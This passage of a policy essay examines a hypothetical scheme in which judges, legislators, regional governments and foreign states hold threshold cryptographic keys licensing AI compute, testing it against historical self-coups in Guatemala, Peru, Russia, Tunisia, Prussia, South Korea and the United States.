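The Korean judges could take their time because the assembly had already suspended Yoon. The other judges had to rule while the president was still giving orders, and he stopped only in Guatemala and in El Salvador's first case.

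A court can act quickly only if it already exists and can start a case itself. Tunisia had no constitutional court when Saied acted. Guatemala had one between 1966 and 1981, but it sat only when someone brought a case, and few people had the right to bring one. García Laguardia notes that it upheld one challenge in 15 years, and the president had asked for that one. A judge who holds a compute key should be able to withhold her signature without waiting for someone to bring a case.

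In urgent cases, a simple majority of that old court's members could provisionally suspend a law if it was obviously unconstitutional and might do irreparable harm. Striking the law down took eight of the twelve votes, and the judges had up to two months to decide. Judges who hold keys could similarly withhold a signature on the first night and hear arguments later.

Judges who act too quickly can also get the facts wrong. On Saturday 20 March 1993, Yeltsin announced on television that he had decreed a period of special rule. The chairman of the Constitutional Court, Valery Zorkin, accused him the same day of attempting a coup. The Moscow Times' *Zorkin Attacks President* (1993) reported that the court opened a hearing on Monday based on the speech and a draft of the decree, because Yeltsin had not yet published the final text. The court issued its conclusion on 23 March, according to HSE's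 *Nikolay Vitrouk*, a profile of a dissenting judge. The decree that Yeltsin then published did not mention special rule.

If the judges had held a compute key, a reserve of allowance on the chips could have covered a mistake like that, but the damage to their reputation might have lasted longer. Zorkin's court was right about the September decree, but by then it had publicly opposed Yeltsin over a text he had not issued.

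### What a key adds to a judgment that nobody enforces

Guatemala's judges had to ask the president's own interior and defence ministers to carry out a ruling against him. In Tunisia, the justice ministry ignored the administrative court that tried to reinstate dismissed judges. Judges who held compute keys would not need a minister to act, because licences expire if enough keyholders refuse to renew them.

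Using the key would enforce only a small part of the judgment. Its holders could deny a president the use of a cluster, but they could not use the key to reopen Congress, free a prisoner or send an army back to barracks.

A key could also help a judgment indirectly. In both Guatemala and South Korea, officers used a formal decision as a lawful reason to stop supporting the president. If AI systems in government offices stopped because judges and legislators had refused to renew them, everyone working there would know that the refusal was real. Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers join the side they expect to win, which suggests that such a visible shutdown could affect which side they choose. But no past case tests this, and a president might persuade people that the keyholders had sabotaged the country.

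The power to stop the government's computers would put judges in more danger. Guatemalan police took over the Constitutional Court's building but left the judges free enough to meet elsewhere, perhaps because an unpublished ruling seemed harmless. If the judges had held this power, Serrano would have had a much stronger reason to find them. Under default-off, he would have gained little by jailing them, but he could have threatened them until they signed.

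### One key for the chamber or one for each member

Since one decree can affect every legislator, the chamber should have one key, divided so that a fixed number of members are needed to use it.

The speaker should not hold the legislature's key alone. In Guatemala, Serrano had the president of Congress under house arrest on the first day, and in South Korea, officers were looking for the speaker within hours. But 73 of Guatemala's 116 members of Congress still met in secret. If the key had been divided among all the members and a simple majority of 59 had been needed to sign, they could have used it with 14 to spare.

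The number of signatures required should be a share of all members, never of those present, so that each detained member counts as a refusal. In December 2024, Yoon's party had 108 of the 300 seats in the Korean assembly. If the police had kept everyone else out, 55 of Yoon's colleagues would have been enough under a rule requiring a majority of those present. Under a rule requiring a majority of all members, he would have needed 151 signatures and could have reached at most 108. Guatemala's absent members used the same principle against Espina.

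Detaining legislators could also block lawful users. If the president detained 150 of the 300 members, the remaining 150 could not approve compute for hospitals even if they all wanted to. In the five-class scheme, the legislature could then not use its key, so three of the other four classes would have to sign.

### A key for the opposition

A majority rule gives the opposition no protection from a president whose party has the majority. In El Salvador, 64 of the 84 legislators voted with Bukele. The other 20 could block a signature only if signing required at least 65 votes. But then any 20 legislators could stop the chamber from signing, whether they were defending the constitution, bargaining for a new road or absent because of illness.

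Designers could instead split the chamber's key into two halves, one for members of the governing parties and one for everyone else, and require both. A majority of each group would decide whether to use its half. Bukele would have needed 11 of the 20 members outside the governing parties as well as a majority of his own side, so the opposition could have withheld its half even after he removed the judges. In ordinary times, though, the rule would let 10 or 11 politicians from losing parties veto the legislature's signature. Voters may reasonably object to that, and it is tolerable only because other classes of keyholders could outvote the legislature.

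Someone would also have to define the opposition, and a president with a majority would want to do it himself. He could sponsor a party that opposes him in name only, or win over individual members. According to Hernández-Pico, 15 members of another party in Guatemala declared themselves independent and backed Serrano shortly before the self-coup, and the public widely believed that he had bought them. Fixing each member's place in the government or opposition half on election day, based on the list she stood on, would at least keep defectors from changing the number of votes needed. In Djibouti, where the vote was unanimous, an opposition key might have had no genuine holder.

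Bribery may be a greater danger for keys than for votes. A legislator who sells her vote has to cast it in front of colleagues and reporters, but she could hand over a secret number in private. Storing the number in a hardware module that does not release it would make this harder, though she could still give away the module. Hernández-Pico also reports claims from well-informed observers that officers bribed members before Congress chose the new president on 5 June. The officers' candidate won 54 votes but lost because he withdrew.

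### Signing in the chamber or from a hiding place

If members may sign only in the chamber, a president who closes the building stops the legislature from signing anything. Under default-off, that also denies him the signature he needs. To get it, he would have to force a majority of members to sign in the chamber. Bukele tried to force a vote this way in 2020, when he took soldiers into El Salvador's assembly. Remote signing makes it easier for surviving members to license lawful use, but it also lets the police pressure members at home, one at a time and without witnesses.

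Whether members should have to sign in person therefore depends on what the signature permits. Designers could require members to sign in the chamber for the large clusters that a government would use, but let them sign from anywhere for a small batch of chips reserved for hospitals, which would have its own keys. The Tunisian members who met by video in 2022 could have signed for the hospital chips from home, and Saied would have gained little by forcing some of them to sign.

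In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to protect its ability to meet in person. Soldiers and police may not enter its grounds during martial law without the speaker's consent, and no one may obstruct members on their way in. A future president might break these rules, as Yoon broke older ones, but the amendment may still help because it applies directly to the officers. On the night of Yoon's decree, they had no clear lawful reason to leave until the members had voted. A police commander who receives the same order now could cite a written prohibition before the vote.

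A machine would sign the licences for the members, as it would for a judge, so they too would have to confirm regularly. If the chamber confirmed once a week and licences lasted three days, the chips could run for up to ten days after the last confirmation, and Serrano's self-coup collapsed after seven. Daily confirmation would cut that to four days. Getting 151 members into the chamber every day, including weekends and holidays, would be hard, which is a strong practical argument for letting them confirm remotely. A compromise would be to meet in the chamber once a week and let any large group of members withdraw their confirmation remotely between meetings. A president would gain little by forcing members to withdraw confirmation, compared with forcing them to give it, although he might do so to cut off his opponents' computing.

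### Judges the president did not choose

In 1993, the Supreme Court, Congress, the president with his ministers, the council of the national university, and the bar association each named one of the five judges on Guatemala's Constitutional Court. Serrano's side had therefore directly named at most one of them. In Russia, parliament had elected the 13 Constitutional Court judges in 1991, and nine of them ruled against Yeltsin. Two courts are thin evidence, but both fit the expectation that judges find it easier to refuse a president who did not appoint them.

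Spreading appointments among several bodies protects a court only while those bodies are independent. If Serrano's self-coup had lasted, he would have chosen the Supreme Court and controlled whatever replaced Congress. Together with his own appointment, this would have given him three of the five seats at the next round. If the judges shared one key and three had to sign, he would have controlled it without dismissing anyone early. Only the university and the bar association would have remained independent, so designers might want to give such non-state bodies a majority of the appointments, or stagger the appointments so that few fall in any one year.

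A president can also enlarge a court. After the 1993 crisis, Russia's went from 13 judges to 19. In The Moscow Times' *Court Joins War of Reason Over Force*, Zorkin said that the executive had found the old court inconvenient and decided to water it down. Six new judges were just enough to do so. If all six had sided with the four who supported Yeltsin in September 1993, a court that had split 9 to 4 against him would have split 10 to 9 in his favour. (They went through a five-month selection in the upper house of parliament, so he could not count on all of them.)

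A divided key is harder to capture by packing a court than a judgment is. A law can give six more people a vote on the court, but only the existing holders can reissue the key to give them shares. If using or reissuing the key had required seven of the 13 Russian judges, Yeltsin's four supporters could not have given shares to the newcomers. The enlarged court could have ruled in his favour, but it could not have signed until he captured three more of the old judges.

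The law could also name deputies in advance, so that a judge's share could still be used if she were arrested. Guatemala's court had five alternate judges alongside its five principal ones. Deputies would help the court to keep signing for lawful users. But if a deputy takes over whenever the principal is unavailable, a president can arrest a brave judge to get a timid replacement, and so gain control of a share that would otherwise have gone unused. The vice presidents of Peru and Guatemala were also deputies chosen in advance, by election. Máximo San Román opposed Fujimori's self-coup in Peru, while Gustavo Espina stood beside Serrano as he announced his in Guatemala.

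A deputy should therefore take over only if holders in other classes agree that the principal is dead or unable to act, much as the Constitutional Court examined Espina's conduct before Congress chose somebody else. Until those holders agree, an arrested judge's share should count as a refusal. Deputies could take over automatically for the hospital batch, where a wrong signature does less harm than elsewhere and a missing one does more.

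## Could states, provinces or cities keep their keys?

Troops who have closed a parliament and a supreme court may control only a few streets of the capital. A governor several hundred kilometres away still has her office, her staff and perhaps her own police, and the president would need a separate order to act against her. This distance is the main reason to give compute keys to states, provinces or cities. How long it would protect these governments depends on what the national government can do to them, which varies widely between countries.

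### Federations and unitary states

A subnational government is hard to remove if it does not owe its existence to the centre. If local voters choose its leaders, the president can't dismiss them as if they were civil servants. If it raises its own taxes, it can pay its staff when the centre stops sending money. It is safer still if it commands its own police, has its own courts, and holds powers that the national constitution protects from ordinary laws and decrees. Few subnational governments have all of these protections.

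Ochoa Cardich's *La regionalización en el régimen constitucional peruano* distinguishes three kinds of state. In a unitary state, regional bodies may have elected leaders, but the central government delegates their powers to them and runs the only courts. A regional state such as Spain has one constitution, which reserves some powers for the regions. In a federation, the member states also have their own constitutions. Peru was a unitary state in 1992. Its president could veto regional laws, and the central government provided about 90 per cent of the regional governments' money.

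Four national executives removed subnational governments by decree, and each decree would also have decided who got a key attached to the office.

| Place and date | Legal means | Who took over the powers |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 20 July 1932 | Emergency ordinance under the German constitution | The German chancellor |
| Peru, 17 April 1992 | Decree law | Councils of seven people named by the president |
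| Russia, October 1993 | Presidential decrees | Regional and local heads of administration, many of them presidential appointees |
| Tunisia, 8 March 2023 | Decree-law | Municipal administrators supervised by governors |

The successors mostly owed their positions to the national executive, so keys attached to these offices would have been captured.

### Peru and Tunisia

Peru's regional governments were little more than a year old when Fujimori dissolved them, 12 days after he closed congress. Four days later he promised regional elections for 8 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Given 12-Month Plan for Democracy*, but they did not take place. Ochoa Cardich notes that appointed councils were still running the regions three years later. A 1998 law of the Congreso de la República del Perú then set up councils of the same name in every department, under a central ministry.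 Peruvians did not elect regional governments again until late 2002, two years after Fujimori left power. If a succession rule had frozen the regional keys until the next regional election, nobody could have used them for ten years.

Saied moved more gradually in Tunisia. After his self-coup, he put the country's 350 elected municipal councils under the interior ministry (Arbi, *Tunisia's 2023 local elections*, 2023). Voters had elected 7,212 councillors in 2018 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Tunisia's Ennahda, Nidaa Expected to Clash over Tunis Mayor Post*), and the opposition party Ennahda ran a third of the councils (International IDEA, *Tunisia*, 2023). Saied then removed all the councils with a decree-law of four short articles.

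L'Orient Today's *Tunisia's Saied scraps post-revolution city councils* reported that the councillors' terms were due to end in late April 2023, so they lost only about seven weeks. But the decree set no date for electing their successors. The official gazette, the Journal Officiel de la République Tunisienne, printed the decree next to *Décret-loi n° 2023-10 du 8 mars 2023* (2023), which created a different set of local councils and generally required new elections within 90 days if one of those was dissolved.

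More than three and a half years later, Tunisia still has no elected municipal councils. The election authority has proposed a vote in spring 2027 but is waiting for the president to call it, according to La Presse de Tunisie's *Élections municipales* (2026). The new councils will also be weaker. Saied issued the decree-law governing them on 30 September 2026, according to Réalités' *Pouvoir local* (2026). La Presse de Tunisie's *Le nouveau décret renforce le contrôle du gouverneur sur les conseils municipaux* (2026) reports that councils will need the governor's advance approval for their decisions and that the interior ministry will control their chief administrators' pay. A council that held a compute key under these rules might need the governor's permission to use it.

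### Russia, 1993

Russia was a federation, and its regional leaders had some success against Yeltsin before he defeated parliament. When he announced special rule in March 1993, he also dismissed Vitaly Mukha, the governor of Novosibirsk in Siberia. Mukha flew to Moscow and won support in parliament, which was about to vote on impeaching Yeltsin. Mukha had his job back within a week, according to *Russian Crisis* (Higgins, 1993).

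After Yeltsin dissolved parliament in September, Mukha helped rally other Siberian leaders. Fourteen of them threatened to cut the trans-Siberian railway unless Yeltsin lifted his blockade of the parliament building. Green Left, a left-wing weekly hostile to Yeltsin, judged in *Yeltsin consolidates his dictatorship* that pressure from the regions seemed likely to force a compromise. Then the army stormed the building, and Yeltsin dismissed Mukha again. This time Mukha checked into hospital and told a television reporter that Novosibirsk had always obeyed orders.

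Mukha held the same office in both months. The main difference was that in March parliament could still threaten Yeltsin with impeachment. Higgins adds that steps such as the railway threat helped to convince Yeltsin that he had to crush parliament. Cutting the line would also have required railway workers and local police to defy Moscow. Refusing to renew a licence would need no such help, but threatening to refuse could provoke the same reaction.

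Many regional and local councils had backed parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Lengthens State of Emergency* (1993). Yeltsin's decree of 9 October, *О реформе представительных органов власти и органов местного самоуправления в Российской Федерации* (1993), closed the lowest tier of councils and gave the regional councils' executive functions to the regional administrations. If a council dissolved itself or could not assemble a quorum, the administration would temporarily take over its remaining functions too.

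Miroshnik's *Упразднение Советов народных депутатов и первые выборы в органы местного самоуправления* describes how this worked in Kemerovo, a coal-mining region of Siberia. On 14 October the regional council met to vote on dissolving itself, but too few members came. The head of the administration, Mikhail Kislyuk, then declared the council's powers at an end. He had said in a 1992 interview that he and his colleagues were the president's people, there to carry out his will. Guatemala's legislators had blocked a successor to Serrano by staying away, but in Kemerovo the members' absence let the executive end the council. Lack of a quorum should therefore never transfer a council's compute key to the administration.

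By mid-October, 16 of Russia's 88 regional councils had dissolved themselves or been dissolved by their governors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Lawmakers Clean Their Desks--if They're Lucky* (1993). In St Petersburg the mayor, long frustrated by the neighbourhood councils, closed them, and police kept members out of their offices. Yeltsin's regional allies were glad to get rid of their local rivals, so he did not have to send his own forces everywhere. Designers would have to decide whether a region's governor or its council holds the key, because each may want to take it from the other.

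Yeltsin treated the republics, the members of the federation with the most autonomy, more carefully. On 9 October he only recommended that they reform their institutions. He repeated the recommendation on 22 October in *Об основных началах организации государственной власти в субъектах Российской Федерации* (1993), in which he ordered the other regions to elect new assemblies. The republic of Karelia kept its old parliament and local councils until new ones were elected. As Miroshnik recounts, 15 republics had declared sovereignty in 1990 and dealt with Moscow through treaties. This suggests that strong constitutional standing can protect a regional government even after a president has won in the capital. The republics' autonomy gave little protection to cities, since republics such as Bashkortostan denied self-government to many of their cities.

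In Peru, Russia and Tunisia, the president closed parliament before he dissolved the regional or local councils. The gap was 12 days in Peru, 18 days in Russia and more than 19 months in Tunisia. If the councils had held keys to chips on three-day licences, they could have stopped the chips in all three countries by refusing to renew the licences. But the presidents could wait because the councils had little power to obstruct them. Councils with compute keys might have been among the first targets.

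### Prussia, 1932

Prussia had far more means to resist. It was the largest state in the German federation, with about three-fifths of the population, an elected parliament, its own courts and a large police force. Even so, the chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed its government in a day.

Article 48 of the German constitution let the national president take emergency measures to restore order. President Hindenburg's *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932) made Papen commissioner for Prussia, with power to dismiss its ministers and take over the prime minister's duties. A second decree the same day gave executive power to the minister of the armed forces. Some Social Democrats and Communists tried to organise resistance, but the labour movement was divided and the army was ready to suppress a revolt, according to *July 1932*, a chronology of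 the Weimar Republic.

The Prussian ministers went to court instead. On 25 July the court refused to suspend the takeover while it considered the case. It issued its final ruling on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover. The judges held that the president could temporarily transfer the state government's powers to a commissioner, but could not remove that government completely and permanently. The commissioners carried on as before, according to *October 1932*, a later part of the same chronology.

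The ruling left Prussia with two governments. The old ministers could still represent it in the Reichsrat, the federal chamber of the states, while the commissioner ran the state, according to *State Court for the German Reich*. A United Press Association report from the time, *Prussian Cabinet*, says the deposed ministers met the next day and resolved to conduct whatever business the ruling allowed them.

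In *Prussia contra Reich*, his closing statement to the court, the jurist Carl Schmitt argued that the question of who represented Prussia was highly political, not a formality. It would have been just as political for a compute key belonging to "the government of Prussia", because both the deposed prime minister, Otto Braun, and Papen could have cited the judgment to claim it. A key that belonged to Braun personally for a fixed term would have stayed with him.

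The nine-key example earlier relied on a governor's police, and Prussia shows why that is risky. Braun's police could have made the takeover harder, but they would have had to fight the army. Braun was also politically weak, because his coalition had lost its majority in April's election and was governing as a caretaker. The takeover was not a self-coup in the narrow sense, since a state government is not a branch of the national one. Article 48 also gave the officials who carried it out a legal reason to obey.

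Before giving keys to states, designers should check whether the country's constitution lets the national government take over or dismiss a state government. India's constitution lets the national government take over a state under Article 356. Spain used Article 155 to dismiss the Catalan government in October 2017. The United States has no clause that lets a president dismiss a governor.

### Regional officials who held out

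The clearest success of a regional government against national leaders came in Moscow in August 1991. A committee of senior Soviet officials, including the vice president and the defence minister, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and declared an emergency. Boris Yeltsin was the elected president of Russia, then one of the 15 Soviet republics. He denounced the committee from the republic's parliament building, crowds gathered to protect him, and commanders did not storm it. The coup collapsed within three days. Yeltsin's election gave him a claim to obedience that the committee lacked, but he also depended on soldiers being reluctant to attack.

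American state officials had a different resource in 2020, their authority over elections. After losing the presidential election, Trump pressed election officials in Georgia, Arizona and other states to undo the results. Pion-Berlin and colleagues treat this pressure as part of the lead-up to his attempted self-coup. In a call on 2 January 2021, he asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin in the state. Raffensperger, a Republican like Trump, refused. In Arizona, the Republican governor, Doug Ducey, had already certified Biden's victory, and the Republican speaker of the state house refused to help replace the state's electors.

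State officials could refuse to alter the 2020 election results because the United States has no national body that counts the votes. Trump needed the states to change their results, and he could neither do it himself nor dismiss the officials who could. A keyholder in a default-off scheme would be in much the same position as those officials.

But the officials faced telephone calls, public attacks and threats from Trump's supporters, not federal troops. Dozens of court rulings had also rejected the fraud claims, so they had good reason to think the law was on their side. Other local officials were less firm. In Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, two Republican members of the election board at first refused to certify the county's results, then changed their minds within hours after a public outcry. If they had persisted, they would have withheld a signature from the lawful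 winner.

Officials who refuse may later lose their power. In 2021 Georgia's legislature removed the secretary of state as chair of the state election board and gave itself the power to choose the chair. A state's succession rule would have to protect a governor's key from her own legislature as well as from the president.

### What the federal government could do to a governor

A US governor has most of the protections that Peru's regional leaders lacked. State voters elect her, her state has its own police and courts, and states get only about a third of their revenue from Washington. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out its programmes. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. A president who ordered a governor to sign a licence would probably lose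 in court on the same principle.

The president would have a better case for overriding the governor's refusal. Under the constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the courts have stopped states from obstructing lawful federal operations. A state law that let a governor switch off computers used by federal agencies would be vulnerable on both grounds. The scheme would be safer from legal challenge if Congress created it and gave the states their keys, but Congress could then take the keys away. Even if the president won in court, the ruling would not in itself give him the governor's signature.

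The disputes over AI laws in 2025 and 2026 concern this kind of override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which it did in January 2026. The order also told officials to consider withholding some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits, funding pressure and persuading Congress. These methods are slow, and after a self-coup a president might not wait for them.

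The National Guard would be an unreliable protector. Governors normally command their states' Guard units, but the president can take command of them in some circumstances. In June 2025 Trump called up about 4,000 members of the California Guard against the governor's wishes, and a federal appeals court let him keep control of them while the case continued. But on 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while the lawsuit there went on. The majority found that the statute he relied on probably applied only where he could legally use the regular military to enforce the law, and that he had not shown he could. Trump announced the following week that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

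The ruling was a real check, but only an interim decision about one statute. It left open the use of the Insurrection Act, an older law under which presidents have used troops inside the country. The ruling came more than two months after the early October order to call up the Illinois Guard. In a self-coup, soldiers would have to choose whom to obey much sooner. State police are a safer choice for a governor because the president has no comparable power to take command of them, but they could not hold off the army.

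Cities are weaker keyholders than states. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may merge or abolish its cities as it likes, subject to its own constitution. A mayor's hold on a key would therefore depend on her relations with the state government. Washington, DC, is even more vulnerable because it isn't part of any state. In August 2025, Trump took control of its police for 30 days under a clause of the city's home rule law. But a city can sometimes gain from answering to both regional and national governments. In Kemerovo, the regional capital's mayor pushed ahead with local elections that Kislyuk opposed. Miroshnik explains that the mayor didn't have to fear dismissal because he had been appointed by Yeltsin, not Kislyuk.

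### Should the state with the data centre hold a key?

A state that hosts a cluster could help to check whether a refusal has worked, and could do so more easily than a keyholder in any other state. Its inspectors could visit the building, and its utility regulator could ask how much electricity the site was using. If the cluster still draws full power a week after its licences run out, somebody has probably bypassed the locks.

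The host state could try to cut the power, which needs no cryptography. But that would also stop hospitals from using the cluster, and some large sites generate their own electricity. The federal government has emergency powers over electricity supply, which the Energy Department used in May 2025 to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. Federal troops could also surround the building, so the state might have physical access for only a few hours.

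A state that hosts a cluster has a financial reason not to stop it. Data centres employ few people once construction ends, but they can bring in a lot of tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of them, relies heavily on that revenue. A governor who stopped a cluster in her own state would put her budget at risk and might drive the next project elsewhere, and the company that owned the site could remind her of this whenever a licence came up for renewal. A governor whose state has no cluster would risk much less by refusing.

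It therefore seems better to separate the two jobs. The host state could inspect the site and report publicly on its power use, while other states held the keys to that cluster. But a state without a data centre might withhold its signature to get a share of the tax revenue, or in the hope that the next cluster would be built there instead.

### Party loyalty and local advantage

Some Republicans refused Trump in 2020, so governors of a president's party may refuse him too, but a scheme should not depend on it. Suppose the 50 state governors shared one key and a majority of 26 had to sign. In early 2026 Republicans held 26 governorships and Democrats 24, so a Republican president could have obtained the signature from his own party alone. A two-thirds threshold of 34 would have required at least eight Democrats. But under that rule any 17 governors could block the signature in ordinary times,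 and each party had more than 17.

Governors may also refuse for bad reasons. In 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock, in defiance of the federal courts. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers to protect the students. A compute key would have given Faubus another way to resist a lawful president, and he would no doubt have said he was defending the constitution. Russian officials likewise accused the regional councils of 1993 of grabbing resources and threatening to withhold taxes, although they worked for the president who was closing the councils.

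In the five-class scheme, all the states would share one key. A governor like Faubus could withhold it only if many other governors agreed, and even then the other classes could license the federal government's chips.

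## Would foreign governments or international bodies hold out?

A key held by a foreign government is the hardest for a president to capture by force, because he can't arrest that government's leaders or take command of its troops, as he can with a governor and her National Guard. He can still offer the government something in return for a signature, and most foreign governments want something from him. The closest equivalents to a foreign key are aid, loans and trade, which outsiders withheld after several self-coups, for very different lengths of time.

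### Peru: an early refusal and a quick return

Bernard Aronson, the US official in charge of Latin American policy, had just arrived in Lima to offer a new anti-drugs programme when Fujimori closed Peru's congress on 5 April 1992. Aronson cancelled the meeting. The next day the United States suspended $164 million in new economic aid and $39 million in military aid, according to *The United States and Peru in the 1990s* (McClintock 2000). Canada, Germany and Spain also cut aid, and the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank suspended loans. Human Rights Watch judges in *Peru* that this response was probably decisive in getting Fujimori to take soldiers off the streets and free the politicians he had detained.

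The Organization of American States (OAS) responded more mildly. Its foreign ministers met on 13 April and resolved to "strongly deplore" the events. They asked member states to reassess their aid to Peru but imposed no sanctions, according to the text in *Documents on Democracy* (1993). McClintock explains that polls showed more than three-quarters of Peruvians approved of Fujimori's actions, and that a trade embargo on Haiti after its 1991 coup had achieved little. She found no sign that any government seriously considered recognising Fujimori's rival, Máximo San Román.

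Fujimori needed a loan of roughly $1 billion that a US-led group of creditors was arranging, because without it Peru could not clear its debts and borrow again. He first proposed a plebiscite on his own rule and refused to hold elections for a constituent assembly. On 18 May, at an OAS meeting in the Bahamas, he promised those elections within five months. He then set them for 22 November, more than a month after the OAS deadline, and wrote the rules himself. The largest parties boycotted the vote, and he had decreed that the new congress could not overturn anything he had done since April.

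Before the vote, in June, the World Bank's board, including the United States, unanimously approved a $400 million loan to Peru, and by September Washington was supporting a $221 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank that it had opposed in April. In March 1993 the United States and Japan provided about $950 million to clear Peru's arrears, and in 1994 Peru received more US aid than any other Latin American country. McClintock attributes the change to what Washington wanted from Fujimori, including free-market reforms and help against drug traffickers and the Shining Path guerrillas.

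If the United States had held a key to Peru's AI compute in 1992 and treated it as it treated loans, it would have withheld its signature from Fujimori in April, while he was purging the courts. It would probably have started signing for him again before Peruvians voted.

### Guatemala: a threat to trade

Serrano faced more pressure and lasted only a week. On 26 May 1993, the day after he dismissed Congress, the State Department announced that the whole $67 million US aid programme was at risk. American labour groups also called for the US to end tariff-free access for certain Guatemalan goods. Local business organisations estimated that losing that access could eliminate 100,000 jobs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy*.

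The United States cut off economic aid within four days and threatened to withdraw the trade preferences, and Europe and Japan soon suspended aid as well. When the vice president, Gustavo Espina, tried to take over, the US secretary of state repeated the trade threat, and Espina gave way two days later. The Center for Global Development's *Déjà Coup and the Forgotten "Autogolpe"* (2009), the source for this account, concludes that merely threatening to restrict exports can be a powerful tool.

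The aid can hardly have swayed the army, which received only about $270,000 a year in US training money. But the trade threat affected exporters, whose support Serrano needed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* argues that the threat of sanctions strengthened his opponents at home and ultimately turned the army against him. His opponents were already defying him when the threats came, though, so nobody can say how much foreign pressure added.

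Refusing a compute licence would resemble the trade threat more than a cut in aid, since it would also hurt private companies that use the cluster. Those companies might put pressure on the president or blame the foreigners.

### Tunisia: wait and see

Saudi Arabia's foreign minister was in Tunis five days after Saied froze parliament. The first senior European visitor, the EU's foreign policy chief Josep Borrell, arrived on 10 September 2021, almost seven weeks after the freeze. Cherif (2021), in *Has the EU Failed Democratic Tunisia?*, says Europeans had some reason for caution, because Saied was popular and defending a despised parliament might have backfired. They also had their own interests; Italy, for example, wanted Tunisia to stop migrant boats and imported Algerian gas through a Tunisian pipeline. Brookings' *Why the West must continue pushing for Tunisian democracy* adds that Western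 governments feared driving Saied towards Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

If the EU had held a compute key on a machine that signed automatically, the machine would have renewed a three-day licence about 15 times before Borrell landed. If the machine had needed regular confirmation, like those of judges and legislators, the EU's indecision would have counted as a refusal. Foreign governments are often slow to decide, so requiring regular confirmation matters even more for their keys.

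Outsiders did withhold a good deal of money later.

| Date | Source and sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | US development agency, $499 million | Agency left the agreement unsigned after the self-coup |
| October 2022 | International Monetary Fund (IMF), $1.9 billion loan | Preliminary deal, with nothing paid a year later |
| June 2023 | EU, loan of up to €900 million | Depended on the IMF deal, and still unpaid in March 2024 |
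| June 2023 | EU, €150 million in budget support | EU released it in March 2024 |
| July 2023 | Saudi Arabia, $100 million in budget support and $400 million in loans | Governments signed the agreement |

Only the first of these refusals was plainly about democracy. The US agency cited "democratic governance concerns", according to the Congressional Research Service. The IMF money stalled over economic reforms, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Tunisia faces rising pressure, record IMF delay over lack of reforms* (2023). The European Commission's *EU comprehensive partnership package with Tunisia* (2023) shows that the EU's offer also included €105 million for controlling migration. When the EU released the budget support, it praised Tunisia's management of its public finances, Eunews (2024) reported. Saied could have had most of the money by cutting subsidies, without reopening the parliament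 he had closed. The Washington Institute described the Saudi agreement as part of his bet on the Gulf states.

Saied was still in power in July 2026, though isolated. Annual EU aid had fallen from around €300 million before the self-coup to about €150 million, according to Henneberg and Yerkes's *Five Years After Saied's Power Grab, Tunisia Is Isolated and Unmoored* (2026). They think the West's initial "wait and see" approach made his takeover easier. US aid had also dropped, to $78 million in fiscal 2023, $55 million of it for security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tunisia* (2025).

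A leader may find it harder to replace a signature than a loan. Saudi Arabia could replace some of the IMF's money, but its signature would not work on a chip that did not list a Saudi key. Saied would have needed to persuade an existing keyholder or buy different chips.

### Does aid help to bring elections back?

Goldsmith's analysis of his database of self-coups suggests that the more economic aid a country receives after a self-coup, the less likely it is to hold competitive elections. Ordinary coups seem to follow a different pattern. *Coups and Democracy* (2013) found that most successful coups after 1991 led to competitive elections, and that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them. One possible reason is that donors can make a new junta earn recognition, whereas after a self-coup they keep dealing with a president they already know.

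Goldsmith calls his analysis illustrative, and it cannot prove that aid prevents elections. Donors may give more to countries that are poor, at war or useful to them, and these countries may be less likely to hold competitive elections anyway. A leader who has given up on elections may work harder to please donors in other ways. Peru fits that explanation, since US aid grew as Fujimori cooperated on drugs and the economy. The amount of aid a country gets is also a poor measure of whether donors threatened to cut it. For a key scheme, the finding supports only a modest warning that a large donor holding a key may have reasons to keep signing.

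### Can one foreign key decide alone?

Many citizens would object to any foreign government having a say over computers that run their hospitals and ministries. The usual reply is that one foreign key can never decide alone. In the five-class scheme, where three of five keys must sign, this is true at the start, because the foreign holder needs two others to grant or block a licence. One key is also not enough to do either in any scheme with *n* keys and a threshold from two to *n* − 1.

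It stops being true once the president has dealt with other keyholders. Lawful users can do without the foreign signature only if

*n* − *c* − *d* − 1 ≥ *k*,

where *c* and *d* count captured and silenced domestic keys. With five keys and a threshold of three, that allows for the loss of just one domestic key. If the president silences the legislators' key and captures the judges', the hospitals need all three remaining holders, including the foreign one. If he captures two domestic keys, a foreign signature is all he needs to run the cluster. The foreign key would therefore matter little in ordinary times but could be decisive after a self-coup. Designers want it for exactly that moment, but citizens have the most to fear from a badly chosen holder then too.

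A rival power that held the foreign key might use a self-coup to paralyse the country or to keep a friendly autocrat supplied. To prevent this, several countries could share the key. If three of five had to sign, one hostile government could not withhold the key or hand it to the president on its own. The president would have to win over three countries, but he could choose the three easiest. After Saied's self-coup, German officials protested angrily, while France was friendly and Italy worried about migrants. In July 1992, Japan restored a $53 million credit to Peru, ahead of most other countries. Requiring four signatures would make the key harder for a president to win, but would let any two countries withhold it from hospitals. Choosing countries that want different things from the president would help more, because one deal on migration or gas could not then win over several of them.

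### Foreign interference and treaty withdrawal

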